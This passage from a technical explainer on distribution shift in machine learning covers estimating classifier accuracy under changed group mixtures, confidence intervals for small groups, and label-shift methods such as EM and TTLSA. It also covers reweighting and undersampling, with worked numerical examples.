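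Some shifts raise accuracy. If the minority share drops from 5% to 1%, accuracy rises from 96.0% to 98.7%, although the classifier has not improved in either group. A large shift can also have no effect. Suppose the majority group of class +1 grows from 47.5% to 80% of the data, the majority group of class −1 shrinks from 47.5% to 15%, and the two minority groups stay at 2.5% each. The mixtures are 0.325 apart and the group accuracies still differ by 67 points, but the growing and shrinking groups have the same accuracy, so the alignment factor is zero and overall accuracy stays at 96.0%.

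### Recomputing a test result for another mixture

Anyone who has the accuracy for each group can estimate accuracy on another mixture without rerunning the classifier. The estimate is $\sum_g \beta_g \hat a_g$, where $\beta_g$ is group $g$'s share of the new mixture and $\hat a_g$ is the measured accuracy in that group. Weighting each test case by $\beta_g$ divided by its group's share of the test set gives the same answer. If minority cases make up 5% of the test set and 50% of the target population, each minority case gets a weight of 10 and each majority case about 0.53.

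*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses such weights to compare subgroups. A classifier might appear less accurate for one subgroup only because that subgroup contains more difficult cases. To control for this, the method reweights both subgroups to the same reference distribution of a chosen variable, such as disease severity, before comparing them. One of its reference distributions assigns zero weight to any value of the variable that either subgroup lacks. Reweighting a mixture has the same limit, because no weight can make up for a group missing from the test set.

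The calculation also needs the new shares, which are hard to estimate if nobody has labelled the groups in the new data. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users write short yes-or-no functions that pick out the properties they expect to become more or less common. These functions can be noisy and can overlap. The method compares their outputs on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then reweights the source data accordingly. In tests on text and images, its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard baselines. However, the method can't correct for a shift in a property that none of the functions captures.

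### Sampling error in small groups

A measured group accuracy is an estimate, and it can be a rough one when the group is small. In CelebA, the worst group for an ordinary model is usually blond men, and the test set has only 180 pictures of them. In one comparison, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ordinary training, which corresponds to 86 correct answers out of 180. The Wilson interval is a suitable 95% confidence interval for such a figure. With $\hat a$ as the measured accuracy, $n$ as the number of cases and $z = 1.96$, it is

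$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 86 out of 180, the numerator is 0.488 ± 0.074 and the denominator is 1.021, so the interval runs from 40.6% to 55.0%. A second model that scores 52% on the same pictures might therefore be no better. The interval accounts only for the choice of test pictures, and retraining the network from another random starting point could move the result further.

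The more familiar Wald interval, which is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give nearly the same answer here. It does badly when the group is smaller or the accuracy is close to 100%. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the Wald interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the Wilson interval avoids this because it is not centred on the measured accuracy. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) checked how often several kinds of 95% interval contain the true accuracy. The Wald interval contained it less than 95% of the time in every setting tested. The Wilson interval's rate was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, for 11 cases and a true accuracy of 95%.

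Recomputing a result for another mixture can magnify this error. If the groups' test cases are independent samples, the standard error of the recomputed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\sum_g \beta_g^2\,\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}.$$

If a classifier correctly labels 944 of 950 majority cases and 16 of 50 minority cases in a test set, its overall accuracy is 96.0%, with a margin of about ±0.8 points at the 95% level. For a population with 50% minority cases, the same data give an estimated accuracy of 65.7% ± 6.5 points. The margin is wider because the 50 minority cases now carry half the weight. A test set of the same total size, with 500 cases from each group and the same accuracy within each group, would reduce the 6.5-point margin to about 2.1 points.

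### Average, mean group and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right in a given population, so it is of little use without that population's group proportions. In an extreme example from Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 93.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the Waterbirds training data. The average could still be high because the two mismatched groups together made up just 5% of its weight.

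Mean group accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have on a population with groups of equal size. It suits an evaluator who cares equally about every group, but few real populations are evenly divided. For the two-feature classifier, it is 65.6%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any mixture of the listed groups could produce. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest one, and it equals the lowest when everyone in the population belongs to that group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum even when the new mixture is unknown, provided that the list of groups is complete and accuracy within each group stays the same. If a harder subgroup within a listed group becomes more common, overall accuracy can fall below that minimum.

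The guarantee can also be very pessimistic. In datasets like Waterbirds, each group contains only one class, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of one group, such as waterbirds on land. A program that always answered "waterbird" would make no mistakes on that mixture. If the new population cannot have more than 50% minority cases, the two-feature classifier's minimum accuracy is 65.6% rather than 31.9%.

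Sampling error lowers the measured worst-group accuracy further, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that is too low by chance. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups and the test set had 50 cases per group, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 74%.

Papers also compute worst-group accuracy in different ways. For each tabular dataset, Kim and colleagues form four groups from each of several attributes, take the lowest accuracy among the four, and average these minima over the attributes. This average can be higher than the accuracy of the worst group they examine in the dataset.

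### Predicting accuracy without test labels

All of these calculations require labelled test cases from every group. Some methods try to avoid this requirement by predicting a model's accuracy from its behaviour on unlabelled data. One of them, average thresholded confidence (ATC), learns a confidence threshold on labelled validation data. It then predicts that accuracy on a new dataset will equal the share of cases on which the model's confidence exceeds that threshold.

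Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of these predictors on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They counted a predictor as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays) covered subpopulation shift, with 30 models each. Their test sets contained only the group that earlier work had found to be the worst. The table compares these three datasets with CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs, and NICO++. COT, another of the predictors, compares the classes a model predicts on the new data with the true classes in the validation data.

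| Test data | Average rank correlation | Effective predictors (of 10) | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.746 | 9 | 0.951 | 0.980 |
| NICO++ | 0.705 | 9 | 0.970 | 0.844 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.059 | 1 | 0.219 | −0.960 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.042 | 0 | 0.392 | −0.922 |
| CheXpert (ill women) | −0.248 | 1 | 0.052 | −0.786 |

The three averages for subpopulation shift were the lowest of all 29. One predictor, MDE, scores most datasets in reverse, even the easy ones, which lowers their averages. Without MDE, the gap is wider, with averages of 0.92 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.06 for Waterbirds.

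Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. An ordinary model trained on CelebA tends to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, because it has learned to associate blond hair with women. The two-feature classifier has the same problem. Its average confidence is 97% on majority cases and 79% on minority cases, where its accuracy is 31.9%. In a population with equal groups, using its average confidence to estimate accuracy would give 88%, but the true figure is 65.6%. Ranking models by confidence can also put them in the wrong order. The best classifier for a training set with 99% majority cases is more confident on minority cases (87%) but less accurate (9.7%).

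Yu and colleagues checked whether narrow subpopulations are difficult in themselves by running five predictors separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, a set of pictures in four artistic styles. These categories have no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlations from these runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. They conclude that spurious correlation plays a key role in the failures. The comparison supports this but does not isolate the cause, because PACS also differs from the three datasets where the predictors failed in its images and in the kind of shift.

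The design of the test sets probably also explains part of the failure. COT and its variant COTT assume that class frequencies change little, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, but a single-group test set contains only one class. Given only pictures of waterbirds on land, a perfect model would label 100% of them "waterbird", while only about 23% of the original data are waterbirds. A model that called most of them landbirds would be closer to 23% and receive a better score, which would explain correlations close to −1. The results are therefore weaker evidence about milder shifts, such as a rise in the minority share from 5% to 15%, where both classes remain in the test set.

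## Estimating the new frequencies and correcting predictions

Group accuracies can be used to predict how far a classifier's accuracy will fall on a new mixture, but they don't improve its predictions. Under within-group stability, anyone who knows the new group proportions can correct the predictions without retraining the model. If the proportions are unknown, unlabelled evaluation data are often enough to estimate them, because these data are a mixture of the same groups as the training data.

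### Correcting predictions for known proportions

Suppose a model gives a probability for every group, not just for every class. Write $q_g(x)$ for its probability that input $x$ belongs to group $g$, and suppose that this is the true probability in the training population. By Bayes' rule,

$$q_g(x) = \frac{\alpha_g P_g(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_g(x) = \frac{q_g(x)}{\alpha_g}\,P_{\text{train}}(x).$$

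In the evaluation population, the probability of group $g$ is proportional to $\beta_g P_g(x)$, where $P_g$ is the same as before. The factor $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ does not depend on the group, so it cancels:

$$q_g^{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{(\beta_g/\alpha_g)\,q_g(x)}{\sum_h (\beta_h/\alpha_h)\,q_h(x)}.$$

This step, called prior correction, divides each group's probability by the group's old proportion, multiplies it by the new one, and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability of a class is then the sum of its groups' probabilities. This avoids having to model what the inputs in each group look like, which would be very hard for images.

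For the blurred Waterbirds photograph from earlier, which has a water background, the model gives 85% to "waterbird on water" and 15% to "landbird on water". Multiplying these by the factors $\beta_g/\alpha_g$, 0.503 and 10.14, gives 0.43 and 1.52, which rescale to 22% and 78%. The model's best guess changes from waterbird to landbird.

In the two-feature example, the correction changes the attribute's contribution to the log-odds from ±2.94 to the value that matches the new mixture. If the minority share rises from 5% to 50%, the contribution becomes zero, and accuracy is 84.1%, compared with 65.6% for the uncorrected classifier. If the share rises to 95%, the contribution changes sign, and accuracy is 96.0%, compared with 35.2% for the uncorrected classifier and 84.1% for one that uses only the core feature.

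Correcting the classifier changes its accuracy within each group. At a minority share of 95%, the corrected classifier is right on 99.3% of minority cases but only 31.8% of majority cases.

The estimates of the new proportions do not have to be exact. If the true minority share is 50% and the correction assumes 40%, accuracy is 83.6%, half a point below the best possible. Assuming 20% still gives 78.8%, about 13 points better than no correction.

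### Estimating the proportions from unlabelled data

Two standard ways to estimate the proportions come from research on label shift, where the groups are the classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) used expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating each case's group and updating the proportions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed black-box shift estimation, which uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each group for cases from each true group.

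A two-group example shows how black-box shift estimation works. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of minority cases and 5% of majority cases as "minority" in held-out labelled data, and labels 35% of the new cases that way. The new minority share $\beta$ must then satisfy

$$0.80\,\beta + 0.05\,(1-\beta) = 0.35,$$

which gives 40%. With more groups, there is one such equation for each predicted group. In a small sample the solution can be impossible. If the classifier had labelled only 3% of the new cases as "minority", the estimated share would be −2.7%.

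EM instead looks for the proportions that make the unlabelled inputs most probable. It uses the model's probabilities, not just its predicted labels, and works as follows for $N$ unlabelled cases:

1. Start with the training proportions, $\beta^{(0)} = \alpha$.
2. In the expectation step, apply prior correction to every case, using the current estimate $\beta^{(j)}$ as the new proportions.
3. In the maximisation step, average the corrected probabilities over all cases to get the next estimate: $\beta_g^{(j+1)} = \frac1N\sum_n q_g^{(j)}(x_n)$.
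4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Up to a constant, the log-likelihood that EM maximises is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_g \beta_g\,\frac{q_g(x_n)}{\alpha_g}.$$

This is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of $\beta$, so it is concave and any local maximum is a global maximum. The estimates stay between zero and one and sum to one at every step. But the formula divides by $\alpha_g$, so EM cannot estimate the share of a group that was absent from training.

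EM has generally done better than the confusion matrix. Lecestre (2026) recounts in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that Saerens and colleagues found EM more robust in their numerical study. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) and Garg and colleagues (2020) later found that EM outperforms black-box shift estimation, but only if the model is well calibrated.

### A worked example with three cases

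Suppose minority cases made up 5% of the training data, and the model gives three unlabelled cases minority probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60. In the first round the assumed share is still 5%, so the correction leaves these probabilities unchanged. Their average is 0.92/3, or about 0.31.

In the second round, the correction multiplies each minority probability by 0.307/0.05 = 6.13 and each majority probability by 0.693/0.95 = 0.73. For the second case, this gives 1.84 and 0.51, which rescale to 0.78 and 0.22. The table shows three rounds.

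| | Assumed share 5% | Assumed share 31% | Assumed share 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Second case | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Third case | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Average (next estimate) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The next estimate is 0.84, and further rounds bring it closer to 1, because the three inputs together are most probable if every case belongs to the minority. The first input is only 2.6 times as likely in the majority group as in the minority, while the other two are 8 and 28.5 times as likely in the minority. The model gave the first case only a 2% chance of being a minority case in large part because the starting share was 5%.

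With only three cases, the most probable proportions can easily be extreme. One remedy is a Dirichlet prior, which in its simplest form adds a few imaginary cases to each group's count before averaging. With one imaginary case per group, the estimate in this example converges to about 0.67. With hundreds of real cases, the prior would matter much less.

### Treating class and attribute as one label

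Estimating only the class frequencies would help little on Waterbirds, where the class shares hardly change and most of the shift is in the backgrounds within each class. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Beyond Invariance* by treating each pair of class and attribute as a joint label. Under within-group stability, mixture shift is label shift for the joint label, so the existing label-shift methods apply. The paper's method, Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA), trains and calibrates a model to predict the joint label, runs EM on unlabelled evaluation data, corrects the predictions, and sums the group probabilities within each class.

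Prior correction changes the weight given to group frequencies, but it cannot supply evidence that the model never learned to extract. A network that relied heavily on the background in training may have learned little about birds. Sun and colleagues therefore train with logit adjustment, a technique from research on rare classes. During training, it adds $\ln\alpha_g$ to each group's logit, the raw score that is later converted to a probability. The added terms account for the group frequencies, so the network's own scores estimate what the probabilities would be if all groups were equally common.

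On a land background in Waterbirds, for example, the added terms give landbirds an advantage of ln(3,498/56) = 4.1 over waterbirds. The network's own scores must overcome this advantage to fit the 56 waterbirds on land, which gives those images more influence on training. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary training followed by division by $\alpha_g$ would give the same scores, so any benefit of logit adjustment comes from how a real network learns from limited data.

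Sun and colleagues compared TTLSA with ordinary training on four benchmarks. In one of them, CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment concerns a demographic minority. The table shows averages over four runs, with models chosen for their average accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Largest group's share, training → test | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, TTLSA | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, TTLSA |
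|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 40.3% | 47.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 67.4% | 56.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 52.2% | 70.1% |

TTLSA improved test accuracy only on Waterbirds, which has by far the largest shift. Logit-adjusted training without EM would reach 94.0% there, based on weighting the reported group accuracies by the test proportions. About 0.8 points of the gain therefore came from the training and 1.2 from the adaptation. On CivilComments, TTLSA lost three points. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had an advantage because the largest group became even more common, which helps a model that specialises in it.

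Adapting to the new mixture can hurt a rare group. When Sun and colleagues selected models for worst-group accuracy, adaptation lowered that accuracy on CelebA from 84.7% with logit adjustment alone to 51.3%. Blond men are rare in the CelebA test set, so a correction that optimizes overall accuracy makes the model less likely to predict that a man is blond. For worst-group accuracy, Sun and colleagues highlight the unadapted model's results.

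### Why calibration matters

EM treats the model's outputs as true probabilities. If the new data have the same mixture as the training data, a calibrated model's average probability for each group is exactly the training frequency $\alpha_g$, so the EM estimate stays at $\alpha_g$. A miscalibrated model might give an average minority probability of 3% when the true share is 5%. The EM estimate would then shift even though the mixture had not changed.

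Neural networks are often miscalibrated, so Sun and colleagues adjust their outputs on labelled validation data from the training population. They use the method of Alexandari and colleagues, which replaces each group's score $l_g(x)$ with

$$\frac{l_g(x)}{T} + b_g.$$

The temperature $T$ makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and the constants $b_g$ correct for groups to which the model systematically assigns too much or too little probability. When Sun and colleagues left out this calibration on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, performance fell and varied more between runs. There was also a large gap between performance with EM's estimates and performance with the true proportions, which suggests that calibration mainly helps by making the estimates more accurate.

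Lecestre proves that the method's estimates converge on the true group proportions as the unlabelled sample grows if the model has canonical calibration and the data can identify the proportions at all. Canonical calibration means that, among cases with the same full set of group probabilities, each group's share matches its predicted probability. Marginal calibration requires a match for only one group at a time. For example, among all cases to which the model gives a 30% probability for group 1, 30% belong to group 1. Lecestre's results for marginal calibration are weaker and do not guarantee convergence.

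### When the data can identify the proportions

EM always returns an estimate, even when many mixtures fit the data equally well. If the birds in Waterbirds were too blurred to recognise, waterbirds and landbirds on water would look the same. Unlabelled photographs would then be enough to estimate the total share of water backgrounds, but not how that share divides between the two groups.

The general condition for estimating the new frequencies without labels is that the group distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose that inputs from group 3 looked exactly like an equal mix of groups 1 and 2. A population entirely from group 3 would then produce the same inputs as one split equally between groups 1 and 2, and no method could tell the two populations apart without labels. If there are only two groups, their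 distributions only need to differ.

The model's outputs must also preserve the differences between the groups. Lecestre points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it outputs the training proportions for every input. But these outputs contain no information about individual cases, so EM would return the training proportions for any new dataset.

### The case for using the attribute

Many methods try to make a classifier ignore the attribute. Sun and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, and they compare the attribute to the prevalence of a disease. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has a 15% chance of being ill if 1% of patients are ill, but an 82% chance if 20% are. A doctor who knew the prevalence among similar patients would be wrong to ignore it. Similarly, if a model can tell a patient's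 sex from an X-ray, and a disease is more common in one sex at that hospital, sex is relevant evidence when the image is ambiguous.

The argument depends on knowing the current frequencies. A classifier that uses outdated frequencies can do worse than one that ignores the attribute, as the uncorrected classifier in the two-feature example does at minority shares above 22.5%. When Sun and colleagues varied the correlation between class and attribute, their adapted models did at least as well as those trained to ignore the attribute. The advantage disappeared when class and attribute were uncorrelated, because the attribute then provides no information about the class.

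A law or policy may forbid decisions that depend on sex or ethnicity, however accurate they are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people often demand equal treatment because they want models to work well in different populations, which adaptation can help achieve.

### Practical requirements and their limits

TTLSA needs attribute labels in training. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues removed up to 94% of them and trained a second model to predict the missing ones. Test accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds, from 95.2% to 95.1%, but fell from 85.0% to 80.4% on CivilComments. The validation data kept all their labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a few labels are enough for the whole procedure. Other researchers use clustering to find groups when there are no attribute labels.

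The method also needs a sample of evaluation data to correct its predictions, and the estimates apply only to the population that the sample came from. In experiments on Colored MNIST, Sun and colleagues used samples of 64 or 512 images, and the larger samples brought performance closer to what the true proportions would give. Without such a sample, users have to assume a new mixture. Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), for example, raise the training proportions to a power, which can make them more equal, but they leave open how to choose the power.

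The most serious limitation is that the method requires within-group stability, because EM treats any change in the inputs as a change in the proportions. Suppose a new scanner produces darker images, and the model's average minority probability rises from 5% to 10% even though the mix of patients is the same. EM's first update would double the estimated minority share, and later rounds could raise it further. The correction would then make good predictions worse. Sun and colleagues note that including more attributes in the joint label makes stability more plausible. But two classes and ten two-valued attributes make 2,048 groups, many of which would have few or no training examples.

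Small violations may do only limited harm. Lecestre considers evaluation data in which a share $\lambda$ of the cases comes from some unknown source, such as a group that nobody listed. Let $k$ be the number of known groups and $n$ the size of the unlabelled sample. If the model's probabilities are exactly right for the training population, then for any $\xi > 0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

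$$\Big(\sum_g |\hat\beta_g - \beta_g|\Big)^2 \le C\left(\lambda + \frac{k\ln(n/k)+\xi}{n}\right).$$

Here $\beta_g$ is group $g$'s share of the uncontaminated cases, $\hat\beta_g$ is its estimate, and $C$ depends on how distinct the known groups are. The bound holds whatever the unknown cases look like. Lecestre derives it for a family of estimators designed to be robust and shows that this family includes the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM computes. The bound therefore applies to EM without any change to the algorithm.

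The result describes how the error grows, but it does not give a useful margin of error. The lemma behind it multiplies $k\ln(n/k)/n$ by 2.1 million to bound a squared distance that is at most 1. With four groups, this term alone stays above 1 until the sample has about 146 million cases. The bound also does not cover the darker scans, which change every image rather than a small share of them.

### Exponential tilting when the attribute is known

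Sometimes the new data include the attribute. A hospital usually knows its patients' age and sex, for example, even if it does not yet know who is ill. The overall frequency of each attribute value is then available directly, and only the class frequencies within each value are missing. Cheng and colleagues design a method for this situation. They assume that for attribute $a$ and class $y$, the ratio of the new frequency to the training frequency has the form

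$$e^{c_y + d_y a}.$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If both $d_y$ are zero, the ratio depends only on the class, which is label shift. With two classes and a two-valued attribute, four parameters describe four ratios, so the formula can represent any change in the mixture. With a continuous attribute such as age, the formula cannot represent some changes, such as the youngest and oldest ill patients at a clinic both becoming more common relative to those in between.

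The method first fits a logistic regression to the labelled training data to predict the class. It then holds this model fixed and chooses the values of $c_y$ and $d_y$ that best distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The parameters are identifiable if the input never makes the class certain and the rest of the input carries information about the class at enough values of the attribute. A two-valued attribute requires this at both values, so in Waterbirds the bird itself must provide some evidence of its class both on land and on water.

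Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, using image features from a pretrained network and combining the validation and test images as the target data. Accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 73.8% without correction and 93.6% for a model trained on the target labels. The method estimated the share of waterbirds at 24.1% (95% confidence interval 21.7% to 25.4%). The true share was 22.2%, and the uncorrected model's estimate was 31.6%.

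Their method can also estimate a classifier's performance without target labels, including its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random waterbird gets a higher score than a random landbird. The uncorrected model's estimate of its own AUC was 0.932, while the true value was 0.786. For the corrected model, the estimate was 0.897 and the true value was 0.930. The correction removed most of the error and left an underestimate. These results depend on a correctly specified tilting formula and enough overlap between the two populations. The method's intervals do not account for a failure of either assumption.

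### Gaussian mixtures for changes inside a group

A group can contain several kinds of case, and their shares can change too. *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) extends the mixture approach to this problem in order to measure a classifier's fairness across demographic groups when the labelled data are unrepresentative.

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones, in women and men alike. In both sexes, 40% of ill people have severe cases, so the true detection rate is 74% for each. If 80% of the ill women in the labelled data have severe cases, but only 40% of the ill men do, the measured rates are 88% for women and 74% for men. The classifier therefore appears to favour women by 14 points, although the true rates are equal. Knowing the correct share of ill women would not correct this error, which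 comes from the mix of severe and mild cases among them.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues model each class as a mixture of several Gaussian (normal) distributions, which can stand for subtypes such as mild and severe disease. They assume that each subtype looks the same in both sexes and in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, though its share can differ. This assumption is weaker than within-group stability, which it replaces, and the method doesn't require subtype labels.

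An EM algorithm fits the model to the labelled and unlabelled data together. It estimates the subtype of each labelled case, and both the class and subtype of each unlabelled case. It then updates the subtype shares in each dataset, the class shares in the unlabelled data, and the centre and spread of every subtype. To estimate a detection rate, it weights each labelled case by the frequency of such inputs in the target population divided by their frequency in the labelled data. In the example, severe cases among women would get a weight of 0.5 and mild cases a weight of 3, which would lower the measured rate to 74%.

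One version of the method compares each labelled case with others of the same class and demographic group. Another uses all labelled cases of the class and needs demographic labels only in the unlabelled data. This is useful when privacy rules keep them out of the labelled data. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues applied this second version to a clinical genetics database with no record of patients' ancestry.

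In simulations where the true values were known, the average error of uncorrected estimates of fairness measures, such as the difference between two detection rates, reached 0.25 to 0.4 when the labelled data were least representative. With either version of the correction, the error rose only slightly as the labelled data became less representative. The version that used all labelled cases was more reliable when one demographic group had few labels.

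These simulations favoured the method, because the data were Gaussian mixtures and the algorithm was given the correct number of subtypes. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also report that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting values. Because it learns the subtypes as well as their proportions, the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at the wrong one. TTLSA avoids this difficulty by keeping the group distributions fixed and estimating only their proportions.

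## Rebalancing and worst-case training when groups are labelled

Prior correction requires the new group proportions, or a sample of the new population to estimate them from. A developer who has neither can still prepare for a change in the mixture if some of the available data have group labels. Rebalancing trains the model for a chosen mixture, often one with equal groups. Worst-case training minimises the loss on whichever mixture the model does worst on.

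### Importance weighting and resampling

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by its group's share of the target mixture divided by its group's share of the training data. The training proportions then cancel:

$$\sum_g \alpha_g\,\frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g}\,R_g = \sum_g \beta_g R_g.$$

Under within-group stability, the weighted training risk therefore equals the risk in the target population. If the target for Waterbirds is an equal mixture of the four groups, each image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4 and each image of a landbird on land gets 0.34. One image of a waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 images of landbirds on land.

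Oversampling draws examples from the rare groups more often, which has the same effect on average. Undersampling deletes random examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds it would keep 224 of the 4,795 training images, and on CelebA about 3% of the data. Even so, Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues in which a network trained on the undersampled CelebA data did about as well on the worst group as methods that used the full dataset.

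Very large weights can make training unstable, because a few examples dominate the result. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) limits them with a relative density ratio. Applied to groups, with a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, this weight is

$$\frac{\beta_g}{c\,\beta_g + (1-c)\,\alpha_g}.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives full importance weighting, and $c=1$ gives every example a weight of 1. For values of $c$ in between, no weight can exceed $1/c$. With $c=0.1$, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 7.0 instead of 21.4.

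Developers without group labels sometimes balance the classes instead, and the effect on minority groups depends on whether they belong to the larger or smaller class. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* finds that undersampling by class lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class, so undersampling removes about 70% of them and leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Undersampling by class keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improves. The study also proposes a compromise that removes part of the larger class and then oversamples the smaller one. The compromise did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not better than undersampling on CelebA.

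### Why weights can lose their effect

A network with enough parameters can bring its loss close to zero on every training example. A weighted sum of zeros is zero whatever the weights, so a network that fits all the data perfectly is optimal for every weighting. Many networks fit the data perfectly, and changing the weights does not make any of them better than the others. Sagawa and colleagues point to experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019), in which importance weighting had little effect on neural networks unless they were regularised.

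Weights can still make a difference before the network has fitted all the training data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, networks trained on CelebA and CivilComments with class weights or oversampling lost worst-group accuracy during long training, until they did no better than networks trained without balancing. The study attributes this to overfitting, because training repeats or emphasises the same few minority examples. Stopping early appeared to prevent most of the decline.

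Undersampling avoids the problem of vanishing weights because it changes which examples the network has to fit. In the two-feature example, predicting from the attribute misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 training examples, while predicting from the core feature misclassifies about 159. After undersampling, 100 examples remain, half of them from minority groups. Predicting from the attribute still misclassifies 50, but predicting from the core feature misclassifies about 16.

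### When undersampling is minimax optimal

Chatterji and colleagues explain why discarding so much data may cost little. By their lower bound, described earlier, excess risk in the hardest problems can shrink no faster than $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. They also prove that a simple algorithm based on undersampling reaches this rate:

1. Delete majority examples at random until both groups have $n_{\min}$ examples.
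2. Divide the range of the input, a single number between 0 and 1, into roughly $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ equal intervals.
3. In each interval, predict whichever class has more of the remaining examples.

With $K$ intervals, the error from treating each interval as uniform is of order $1/K$, and the error from having few examples in each is of order $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. Setting $K$ to $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ balances the two, making both of order $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$. Undersampling is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no algorithm has a better rate in the worst case.

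The conditions are those of the lower bound: equal groups at test, smooth distributions, and groups that either are the classes themselves or share a labelling rule but have little overlap in their inputs. Chatterji and colleagues measure overlap by $\tau$, which is 0 when the groups have no inputs in common and 1 when their input distributions are identical. Their lower bound for groups with a shared labelling rule is

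$$\text{excess risk} \ge \frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the expression in brackets is 200 when there is no overlap, 1,190 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and 10,100 when $\tau$ is 1. Majority examples therefore become useful once $\tau$ is well above the ratio of minority to majority examples, here 1%. The guarantee for undersampling does not improve with overlap, so a better algorithm might exist when the groups overlap.

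A worst-case result also doesn't rule out better methods for problems with more structure than smoothness. For example, a network can learn what a gull on land looks like from a photograph of a gull on water, if it can separate the bird from the background. Chatterji and colleagues likewise conclude that an algorithm has to exploit the structure of the shift to beat undersampling. In the results they collect, undersampling is not always close to the best method, and trails it by nine points on MultiNLI.

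### Weights between the training and target mixtures

Full importance weighting aims at the right mixture, but it relies heavily on a small number of examples. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that a less complete correction can give a lower risk when data are limited. They consider two groups, with $n_1$ minority and $n_0$ majority examples. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the minority's shares of the training data and the target population, and let $\lambda$ be the total weight that training gives to the minority. Ordinary training uses $\lambda=\alpha$, and full correction uses $\lambda=\beta$. Their bound on the expected excess risk in the target population is

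$$B(\lambda-\beta)^2 + V\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}\right).$$

The first term is the bias from training for the wrong mixture. The constant $B$ is larger when the two groups pull the model in less similar directions. The second term is the variance from a finite sample, and $V$ depends on the loss and the regularisation.

With 200 minority and 1,800 majority training examples and a target minority share of 50%, reweighting fully to the target makes the variance term as large as it would be with 720 equally weighted examples. Giving the minority a total weight of 30% instead raises this effective sample size to about 1,385. Ordinary training weights every example equally, so its effective sample size is the full 2,000.

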